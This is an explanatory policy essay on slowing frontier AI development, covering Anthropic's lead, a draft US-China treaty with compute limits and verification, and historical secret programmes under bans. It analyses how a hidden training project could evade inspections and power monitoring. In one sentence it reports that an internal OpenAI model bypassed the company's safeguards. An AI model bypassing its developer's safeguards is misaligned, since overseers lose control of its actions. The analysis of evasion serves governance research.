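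The estimate is rough. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower. Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions may help protect the company's lead, since rivals who learned how it sped up could copy it.

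If Anthropic moves at twice its old speed and a follower still moves at that old speed, the lead grows by a month every month. Anthropic could then halve its speed and stay just as far ahead. If it were moving at 1.4 times the follower's speed, it could slow down by about 29%, and at 1.1 times, by only about 9%. This is the most hopeful case for pacing, since the leader could slow down without losing any of its existing lead.

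How long a leader can slow down depends on whether its followers are speeding up too, and Anthropic's nearest rival, OpenAI, seems to be. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's data that errors in predicting text have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 through 2025. This factor can't be compared with the one in METR's study of Anthropic, which measured something different.

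Chinese developers may also speed up once their models are good enough to do research. Suppose a leader six months ahead stops completely, and the follower's speed doubles after three months because its own AI has started to help. The follower covers the first three months of the gap in three months and the rest in six weeks, so it catches up after 4.5 months instead of six.

Faster progress also shortens the time left to prepare. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If so, even a six-month delay would be a large share of the time remaining.

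### Spend the lead on safety, or bargain with it

Amodei wants to slow down as far as the lead allows. He thinks democracies have enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that they have other ways to restrain China. He still opposes a full pause, although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it "ever came to believe differently" about whether AI can be built safely. As with its earlier promises, Anthropic itself would decide whether that condition had been met.

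Lifland thinks safety requires many years of slower development, far more than America's lead allows, so he argues that America should pause first and negotiate with China. The pause would give them more time and show China that America is serious. If talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, America would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

The fallback in this plan is close to what Amodei proposes to do from the start. Lifland also supports much of the law Amodei wants, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, though he wants longer waiting periods. He would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research than rely on judgements about whether a model is safe enough, because the science behind those judgements is still too weak.

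A full stop uses up a month of lead for every month of talks if the follower keeps its normal speed. With a nine-month lead, talks that failed after six months would leave only three. Lifland's plan therefore needs a deadline, or early signs of whether China will agree. Amodei's plan risks using the whole lead on a year of safety work and then finding that alignment needs five years, which would leave America with no agreement and no lead to bargain with.

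Häggström thinks a company that fears it may destroy the world should stop whether or not anyone follows, a position known as SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". A commenter on StanislavKrym's post put the counterargument in numbers. Suppose Anthropic believes things have an 80% chance of going well if it races, but 60% if it leaves the race to others. Stopping alone then looks worse than racing, provided it changes nobody else's behaviour. If stopping might bring about a general slowdown with a 95% chance of going well, Anthropic should stop once it thinks that response is at least 57% likely. Few people who have watched the industry would put it that high today, but a leading company announcing a complete stop would be stronger evidence of danger than anything its rivals have seen so far.

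The most important disagreement between Amodei and Lifland, and the hardest to settle, is about how long alignment will take. Anthropic's delay will provide a little evidence. If the company finds in January that it has met its higher standard, that fits Amodei's view, though Anthropic set the standard and will judge whether it has met it. If it has to extend the delay more than once, Lifland's view that alignment will take years will look more plausible.

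How much Chinese progress depends on copying should become clearer sooner. American companies are making distillation harder, so if Chinese models fall steadily further behind during 2027, copying was probably important and the lead will give American companies more time than the simple arithmetic suggests. Chip controls would make this result harder to interpret because they would also widen the gap. If Chinese developers keep up anyway, or show the same acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, American companies could slow down for only a few months before losing their lead. Amodei would then have to give up his extra year or two, or join Lifland in seeking a deal with China first.

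## A treaty to halt AI development, and how it would be checked

Lifland's plan needs America and China to negotiate a slowdown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a full draft of a treaty they might sign, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit whose leaders argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone.

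The parties to the treaty would be states, and each government would bind its own companies by law. This would remove the antitrust problem and let governments punish companies that cheat. But governments might cheat too, so most of the draft is about how rival states could check on each other.

### Who would decide, and what they would forbid

An Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. It would act only by consensus, so either country could block a decision. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose new limits. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

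Other countries could join without a seat on the council, and they would have a reason to, because members could not sell AI chips to outsiders without special permission. Scher and colleagues think nearly every state would follow if the two leading powers signed. They also think a halt by those two alone, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably last only a couple of years before the next closest country caught up.

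The draft measures training in arithmetic operations and chips in H100 equivalents.

| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Over 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Over 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training a model | 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training a model | Under 10^22 operations | No oversight |
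| Keeping AI chips together | Over 16 H100 equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

The ban starts at about a hundredth the size of the largest training runs in 2025. Scher and colleagues set it that low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists three looser proposals, one that bans training runs above 10^25 operations and two that ban them above 10^27.

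Companies could go on running the models they already have, and the technical body could exempt work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

The treaty would also restrict research into better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for spreading training across many sites, and more advanced chips. The technical body would ban some of this work outright and monitor the rest. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

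### What happens after a breach

A member that suspects another can ask for an explanation, which is due within five days. It can also ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The host must give access within 24 hours of the council's decision, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

The council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own soil. This is a serious gap in a treaty meant for two countries that don't trust each other. They could still watch each other with satellites and spies, and the draft forbids members to interfere with that.

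If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the offender to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. A single member may take them on credible evidence, against members or non-members. That member has to publish what it is targeting and when it will stop, and the other members agree not to retaliate. The council reviews the action.

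Nobody would have to prove what the offender intended. The draft treats any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

A country can leave the treaty on 12 months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. A state that has decided to leave may refuse to do this. As Scher and colleagues acknowledge, North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear programme.

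### What inspectors could check

New chips would be the easiest to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory they use, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered building, and halt production wherever they couldn't do this. China's own chip industry complicates this, but it is hard to hide.

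**Chips already sold** are a bigger problem. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use this count, expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues say smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

The draft sets deadlines for finding these chips, starting with the largest clusters. The deadlines roughly match the time each cluster would need to complete a banned training run.

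| Cluster (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Registered by | Usefulness of satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | None |

This schedule conflicts with the treaty's text, which gives members 120 days to register and consolidate every cluster above the limit. The two-year figure is more believable for the smallest of these clusters.

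**Declared data centres** should be fairly easy to monitor, because inspectors know where the chips are and only have to find out what the chips are doing. The draft allows resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and heat. Inspectors can rerun a declared job to see whether it gives the same result. They can also restrict the connections between chips, because training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If none of this gives enough assurance, the chips have to be switched off.

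Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested how well power-meter readings can be used to detect AI training. In their simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that an operator had declared as ordinary use of a model, with a 1% false-alarm rate. When the operator tried to hide the training, it still detected at least 87% of runs within a day. These detection rates are high, but they come from simulated data, and false alarms would add up. If inspectors ran one such test a day at each of 500 data centres, they would get about five false alarms daily.

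**Hidden data centres** are much harder to check. A site with 100,000 H100s is hard to conceal because it draws about 130 megawatts (MW), according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Satellite detection works well down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, where the cooling equipment still looks unusual for the size of the building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that found every data centre above 10 MW in its test images and none of the four below. A 100-chip facility fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors cannot rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if someone is deliberately hiding it. But they rely on public research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

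Electricity records could reveal smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) cites the Canadian utility BC Hydro, which compared readings along its network to find cannabis growers who were stealing power, and cut annual theft by over 80%. AI chips are similarly conspicuous because they run day and night.

A project could still divide its chips among buildings that already use a lot of power, and then inspectors would have to visit. Parshall estimated how many random inspections a year the United States would need to find at least one part of such a project within two years.

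| Size of the hidden run | 90% chance of finding it | 95% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 33,100 | 40,000 | 52,900 |
| 10^26 operations | 5,400 | 6,700 | 9,800 |
| 10^27 operations | 620 | 800 | 1,200 |

Large projects are easier to detect because inspectors need to find only one of their many sites. Suppose 100 of 100,000 suspect buildings contain hidden chips. Inspectors who visit 3% of the buildings at random have about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of missing all 100. If only ten buildings contain chips, inspectors have to visit 26% of the buildings to have the same chance of missing them all.

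America's workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so the numbers of inspections needed in the two larger cases look manageable. But the smallest run in the table is ten times the treaty's limit, and a run at the limit would be harder to find. Parshall also assumes that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips.

More importantly, these estimates assume honest electricity records. That is reasonable when a government is looking for a private violator, but a government that was itself violating the treaty could falsify the records. Foreign inspectors would then have at most 20 visits a year, which the host could veto, so they would need a tip about where to look.

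People are the most likely source of such a tip. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Governments could interview them, track where they work, and place auditors in risky organisations. The draft protects whistleblowers and offers them and their families asylum. Suppliers could help too, since data centres use many specialised parts besides chips, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes.

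Ideas and code are the hardest to control. A few researchers with ordinary computers might find a better training method and could email it abroad. Scher and colleagues admit that small efforts like this could escape notice. Their main safeguard is to limit all monitored training to a list of approved techniques. Inspectors who found an unfamiliar method in use would know that somebody had been doing forbidden research, but a hidden project would not submit its code for approval.

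The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on what a cheat hopes to gain. Parshall uses the standard rule that a rational cheat goes ahead if the chance of being caught is below gain/(gain + penalty). A government that values success at nine times the penalty would cheat unless the chance of being caught was at least 90%. In Gan's model, a 32% chance was enough to deter cheating because the prize was much smaller. A leader who expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would be much harder to deter.

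### A hidden project with 1,000 chips

Suppose a government hides 1,000 H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed. Together they would reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 29 days. The draft's schedule gives 12 days because it assumes faster, less precise arithmetic. The site would draw one or two megawatts, too little for satellites to pick out reliably.

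1,000 hidden chips can break the treaty within a month, but would take about eight years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the scale of the largest in 2025. Training a model of a given ability doesn't always take the same number of operations, however, so that delay offers little reassurance.

The number of operations needed for a given capability keeps falling because researchers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. They hope the research ban would slow this down, and Parshall's calculations assume an efficiency gain of 50% a year under such a treaty. The table shows how long the 1,000 chips would need to train a model that takes 10^26 operations when the treaty begins.

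| Years since the treaty began | If efficiency triples each year | If it grows 50% each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9 years | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 2.6 years | 5.3 years |
| 2 | 11 months | 3.5 years |
| 3 | 107 days | 2.3 years |
| 4 | 36 days | 1.6 years |
| 5 | 12 days | 1 year |

The project would finish soonest if it waited for better methods before it started training. If efficiency triples every year, it would wait about two years, train for 11 months, and finish 2.9 years after the treaty began. If efficiency grows 50% a year, the fastest plan takes 5.3 years. A model that needs ten times as many operations would take about five years at the faster rate and 11 at the slower one. These estimates assume the project learns of every new method, so they are close to the worst case.

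A fixed limit weakens in the same way even if nobody hides anything. At a threefold yearly gain, a permitted run of 10^24 operations would produce a model of 2025 frontier quality after about 4.2 years. At 50% a year, that would take about 11 years. The treaty body could lower its limits to compensate, but at the threefold rate the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three, when inspectors would be looking for single computers.

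Some of this has happened already. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 operations based on the methods of mid-2025. If efficiency has tripled yearly since then, a training run of that size now achieves about what 4 × 10^24 operations did then, which is roughly the amount used for DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. Progress may have been faster, judging by METR's analysis of OpenAI's models, though some of the gain METR found may come from extra computing power.

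Progress can also jump suddenly above its average rate. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery like that could make the limits obsolete before anyone could change them.

Methods for training across many small sites are improving too. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that technical controls alone no longer close this gap, though chip registers combined with whistleblowers, inspections and intelligence work still could. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. So the treaty could probably halt AI development for several years, and perhaps a decade if the research ban worked, but not indefinitely.

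### Objections and the replies to them

Many people will object most to the restrictions on research. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that a treaty limiting only computing power would fail as methods improved. In the table, the ban nearly doubles the time the hidden project needs, which supports their argument. But the ban would cause that delay only if it worked, and research is the activity that inspectors are least able to see.

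The treaty would also intrude on companies and states. Foreign officials would sit in American data centres and examine training code and data, some of it commercially valuable or secret. The draft bars inspectors from removing data and allows lighter checks at military sites. These limits make the treaty easier to sign, but the lighter checks also give a government an obvious place to cheat.

Critics worry that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues concede that it could, but they think the present course is worse because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. Sharing control between two governments limits what either can do alone, but it also gives them a veto over everyone else's AI.

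No neutral body enforces the rules. The technical body has inspectors but no force of its own, and the council can't act against either founding member without that member's consent. Scher and colleagues say this reflects where power lies, and that neither country would trust an outside body to protect it. They are probably right, but this means the treaty ultimately depends on each country's own intelligence services.

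Enforcing the treaty by force could lead to war. Scher and colleagues reply that states already attack programmes they fear, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They think written rules would make the threat clearer and harder to abuse. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the two countries best able to break this treaty both have them. A strike on a Chinese data centre could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. It is more believable that the other side would punish a violation by starting to race again.

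The draft treaty lets people keep using existing models because, as of August 2025, those models did not seem able to advance AI research much. METR's November findings at Anthropic suggest that today's models can. Scher and colleagues wrote that once such models exist, a treaty must control their use as well as their training, and that the controls would have to be more invasive. A treaty signed today would therefore need more monitoring than the one they drafted.

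### Plan A

In July 2026 the forecasters at the AI Futures Project published a less severe proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It would postpone superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which America and China regulate frontier AI together, so that neither has to fear the other cutting corners.

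The plan would slow AI development rather than freeze it. AI research would become transparent, and many companies and countries could catch up to near the frontier, according to the blog post *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. The agreement would ban runaway self-improvement while people spent about a decade on alignment. Life would still change very quickly. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that, in the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

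Making all research public is another way to deal with hidden ideas, because neither side would have to wonder what the other has discovered. But a project with hidden chips could read the research too, so the faster column of the table would be closer to the truth. One critic, in the forum post *AI 2040 Plan A*, rejects the plan on similar grounds, saying it does nothing to stop or slow dangerous research. Letting others catch up would spread power more widely, but more developers would then be able to break the agreement.

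A more sympathetic review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, predicts that AI will help enforce the deal, for instance through reliable lie detection, but notes that these tools will be weakest when the deal starts. Efficiency gains also make cheating easier each year, so the deal would become more stable only if inspectors' tools improved faster than cheats' methods.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

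The two governments are far from either plan. Before President Xi's visit in September 2026, their economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The summit then ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

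Besides the incident channel, the leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", in the White House wording quoted by *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the same two measures and gives November as the date of the next round. Neither government promised to limit, declare or inspect anything.

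Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage route to their treaty. The early stages consist of joint declarations, tracking chips, secure lines between senior officials, yearly confidential reports on the most dangerous systems, and advance notice of large training runs. The September channel is one of these measures. Limits on training come only in the third stage.

Advance notice of large training runs would be a more informative next step. It would not restrict training, but each government could check the other's notices against its own intelligence. If both governments proved honest for a few years, a limit would be easier to negotiate. However, if efficiency keeps tripling every year, the computing power needed to cheat would fall by two thirds for each year spent building that trust.

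## Secret work under a ban by governments and individuals

Sceptics of a pause think that a ban would move AI research into secrecy instead of ending it. Two well-documented cases from biology help test this claim. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing a treaty against it, and the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui edited the genes of human embryos after leading scientists had called for restraint.

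### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Britain's first draft also banned research and allowed inspections. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that the Soviet Union opposed the British proposal until 1971, and that the text it then negotiated with the United States contained neither the research ban nor the inspections. Western governments gave up inspections to get a Soviet signature. The United States had already announced in 1969 that it would end its offensive programme.

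At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of a biological weapons programme that dated from 1928. The programme violated the treaty from March 1975, when the treaty took effect.

The Soviet biological weapons programme was already secret before the treaty, but the treaty made the secrecy stricter. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, the programme had a higher classification than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal.

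Suspicion of the United States probably helped supporters of the Soviet weapons programme. Zilinskas thinks that Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge, argued that the Americans had merely moved their weapons work into companies and universities. The FBI and the US Army had encouraged this belief until mid-1971 by using a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret programme. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the false reports did not affect the Soviet decision. But without inspections, the United States had no good way to prove that it had stopped. A government considering a secret AI project could just as easily claim that its rival already had one.

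### Fourteen years before a defector

Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran other parts. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in all. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, put the programme's total staff at about 70,000, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Some 40,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, including about 9,000 scientists and engineers. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the leadership made its decisions.

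The first serious leak came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk after maintenance staff failed to replace a filter. At least 68 people died, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). The true number is uncertain, partly because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, as *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* notes. Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat.

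A Russian-language newspaper in West Germany reported the accident that October. American analysts re-examined their satellite images from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks near the facility. They correctly concluded that the meat story was false, but for years they could not persuade everyone, because anthrax occurs naturally in the region and Moscow kept investigators out. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, called the Soviet explanation "completely plausible" in 1988.

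Meselson changed his mind after he was able to visit the city in 1992 and 1993. The resulting study, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military facility.

The size of the programme stayed hidden until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. The Federation of American Scientists notes that he revealed it to be ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. By then the treaty had been in force for more than 14 years.

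The Soviet programme also continued after it was exposed. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published internal Soviet documents in which officials discussed keeping up the false story. American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow about the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. In August 1990 the Soviet foreign minister still replied, "We have no biological weapons."

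Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, admitted the truth to President Bush in February 1992. In May he told a Russian newspaper that military research had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. The interview received little attention until the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79* (1992) reported it. In September the United States and Britain believed the programme was still running. Russia then agreed to open its military laboratories, but talks on access collapsed in 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

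The Soviet case is strong evidence that a powerful state can break an unverified ban for well over a decade, even with tens of thousands of people involved. It is weaker evidence that a treaty with inspections would fail, because the treaty the Soviets broke had none. Negotiators later tried to add inspections, meeting in 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001 that produced a draft with more than 1,000 disputed passages (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, 2022).

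The United States rejected a compromise text for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, saying it would be ineffective. It also wanted to protect its biodefence secrets, and its drug and biotechnology companies feared that inspectors would expose their trade secrets. AI developers have similar worries, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's reports show.

The sceptics' second claim, that power passes to whoever works in secret, has less support. The Soviet Union had little competition in the field after its main rival stopped. Yet in 1990 its stockpile still consisted of older types of weapon, which could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska. The secret programme was dangerous to Europe and China, but it did not win the Cold War or save the Soviet state.

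### He Jiankui's experiment

In December 2015 an international summit in Washington considered germline editing, which alters the genes of embryos, eggs or sperm so that the resulting children can pass the changes on. The summit's statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), called any clinical use "irresponsible" until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour. It said laboratory research could continue. Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had called for the DNA moratorium in 1974, were on the committee that wrote the statement.

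The statement carried no penalty, and a competing one soon followed. In early 2017 a committee of the American academies concluded that clinical trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria.

That March, He Jiankui began recruiting couples in which the husband had HIV, offering to alter a gene in their embryos so that the children would resist infection. The medical need was slight, because clinics could already prevent a father's virus from reaching the child (Cohen, 2019, *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'*). Twin girls were born in October 2018, and a third edited child was born later.

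There are three accounts of who paid for He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment. He told a conference that he had used his own savings and start-up money from his university. Investigators in Guangdong province concluded that he had raised the funds himself. But Williams's *CRISPR Babies Trial May Have Been Government Funded* reports that his team's documents named government funding, and Quartz's *China might have funded the Crispr baby experiment it distanced itself from* identifies China's science ministry and a Shenzhen science agency among the bodies listed. These documents do not prove that those bodies knew what they were paying for. Still, he had support from public institutions, which provided his university position and a reported start-up grant of $6 million.

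The experiment was not very secret either. His publicist later listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what he was doing, including scientists, business executives and at least one Chinese politician. Several objected strongly. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, told him that the experiment risked the child's health and that he would "rather not be kept in the loop". Two unnamed sources told Cohen that a member of the summit's organising committee also knew some months beforehand and criticised the work.

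None of these people made it public. *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (Schaefer, Labude and colleagues, 2020) argues for an international channel through which such people could report what they know. The story came out in November 2018, about 20 months after recruitment began, because a journalist found a description that He Jiankui himself had posted in a Chinese clinical trial register. He had planned to announce the births within months anyway.

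He lost his university post and the leadership of his company. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally, and it also convicted two colleagues (*Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*). Provincial investigators had accused him of forging ethics papers and evading supervision (*Making sense of it all*), but they released no evidence for outsiders to check.

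He Jiankui gained fame but no useful lead. Other Chinese groups had already edited human embryos that could not develop, so the method was not new. One of the twins had the change in only one copy of the gene and would not be protected from HIV. More than a year after the births, his paper was still unpublished, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019). A plan to open a clinic with a New York fertility doctor fell through.

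Restraint mostly held after the scandal. The organisers of the next summit judged the risks still "too great to permit clinical trials" but wanted to define a path towards them, while several prominent scientists called for a moratorium (*Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*). China tightened its rules, and nobody appears to have confirmed another birth from an edited embryo since. In September 2026, Stein reported that a New York company, Origin Genomics, was working openly towards editing disease-causing genes in embryos (*This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). The 2015 statement allowed such laboratory work, and a company that needs customers and regulatory approval has good reason to do it in public.

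### What a private AI project would cost

He Jiankui needed a small team and a few million dollars. Leading AI development costs far more, but how much more depends on whether the secret developers want to match an earlier model or stay at the frontier.

The table shows what a 100-day training run would need, assuming an H100 chip costs $30,000 to buy or $2.50 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Runs of 10^26 operations were among the largest in 2025, and today's largest may be closer to 10^27.

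| Training run | Chips for 100 days | Price of the chips | Rent for the run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^24 operations (about DeepSeek-R1) | 1,200 | $35 million | $7 million | 1.5 MW |
| 10^26 operations | 29,000 | $870 million | $170 million | 38 MW |
| 10^27 operations | 290,000 | $8.7 billion | $1.7 billion | 380 MW |

Renting is much cheaper, but the cloud provider would know that somebody was using 29,000 chips. A secret project would have to buy them, and buildings, networking and power equipment might add half the price of the chips again. It would also need experienced people, who would cost $600 million a year if it hired 300 at an average of $2 million each. The first year would cost about $2 billion in total for a training run of 10^26 operations and about $14 billion for one of 10^27.

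Keeping up with the leaders would cost even more, because each final training run depends on many earlier experiments. If OpenAI still uses half its compute for research, its planned spending for 2026 implies about $25 billion for research. A follower who copies published or stolen methods can skip many of the failed experiments.

About twenty governments spend more than $14 billion a year on defence, so they could afford a secret AI project, but far fewer could get the chips and staff for one. The United States and China have both. Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have the money but need American permission to buy the best chips.

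Many billionaires could afford a $2 billion project. Only about fifteen people had fortunes above $100 billion in 2025, and even they would struggle to spend $25 billion a year for long. Their wealth is mostly in shares, and large sales by company insiders become public. A lone billionaire would also have to hire hundreds of specialists whom every AI company is trying to keep, and explain to chip suppliers what the chips were for. Hiring would be easier during a pause, because the companies would have less for their researchers to do.

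The sceptics' scenario of a wealthy individual working in secret is much more believable if that person already controls an AI company that is a party to the pause. A training run of 10^26 operations would take less than 5% of the chips that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through his voting shares, and its AI division would need about 3% of its chips. Neither man would have to buy anything, hire anyone or put up a new building.

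### A company that only appears to stop

AI companies can keep a model to themselves for months without trying to deceive anyone. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The public knows about some internal models only because something went wrong, as when one bypassed OpenAI's safeguards in September 2026, or because the developer let METR examine data on them.

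A company that secretly trained a new model during a pause could benefit from it without selling it. The model could write the company's software and speed up its research, and the company could present the improvements as soon as the pause ended. Rivals might suspect cheating, but they would find it hard to tell whether the improvements came from a forbidden training run or from a good idea somebody had during the pause.

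Employees are the most likely people to expose secret AI work under a ban, but there is reason to doubt they would. About 60 people knew or suspected that He Jiankui was trying to create gene-edited babies, and none of them went to the press.

However, a secret is much harder to keep when many people know it. The table shows how likely a secret is to last a year if each person who knows it has the same independent chance of revealing it that year.

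| People who know | 1% chance each | 0.1% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 55% | 94% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 37% |

A company could probably hide forbidden work among 60 loyal people, but not among 1,000 who were even slightly inclined to talk. Employees do not decide independently whether to talk, because they may all trust the same chief executive, or all lose that trust in the same week. The chance that someone talks can fall very low when a state punishes disclosure and controls who may travel, as in the Soviet programme. But AI researchers in democratic countries can resign, and many have already signed public statements about the dangers of their work.

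Legal protection should make employees more likely to speak up. A California law signed in September 2025 protects some employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. It covers those who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

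This law would help less with a broken pause. Breaking a voluntary agreement is not in itself illegal, and a researcher who trains models may not count as someone who manages safety risks. Companies could partly fix this by writing the pause into the safety frameworks that California requires them to publish, because failing to follow a published framework is illegal. But the fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that can spend billions on compute, so the publicity would probably hurt it more.

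Reports also have to reach somebody who will act on them, and that reportedly did not happen at OpenAI before the summer's attacks. Under a pause, an embedded evaluator could receive reports directly and check them against the company's computing records. That would help people in the position of He Jiankui's confidants, who could object to him but had no obvious body to tell.

### Which secret actors are plausible?

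The evidence for secret work under a ban is strongest for governments. The Soviet Union had a motive, plenty of staff, and the power to silence witnesses and refuse inspectors, and it violated the biological weapons ban on a huge scale. The United States and China have the same advantages today, along with large AI industries. But not every government cheats under a ban. The United States gave up its offensive biological programme, and Soviet intelligence never found the secret American effort described in the false reports.

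Neither of these two cases closely resembles a company cheating during its own pause, so the evidence on this kind of cheating is indirect. Such a company has the easiest task, though, since it already has the chips, the staff and a legitimate reason to use them. Under a voluntary agreement without inspectors, it is probably a more immediate threat than a foreign government, because it starts at the frontier and could gain an advantage within months.

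The lone wealthy outsider is the least plausible of the three for now. He Jiankui is a poor precedent, because his experiment was cheap and he depended on public institutions. Falling costs could change this. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps dropping by two thirds a year, then in two years about 3,200 chips, costing about $97 million, could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations to train today. An outsider might then match the best models of 2025, but would still be behind any company that had kept working.

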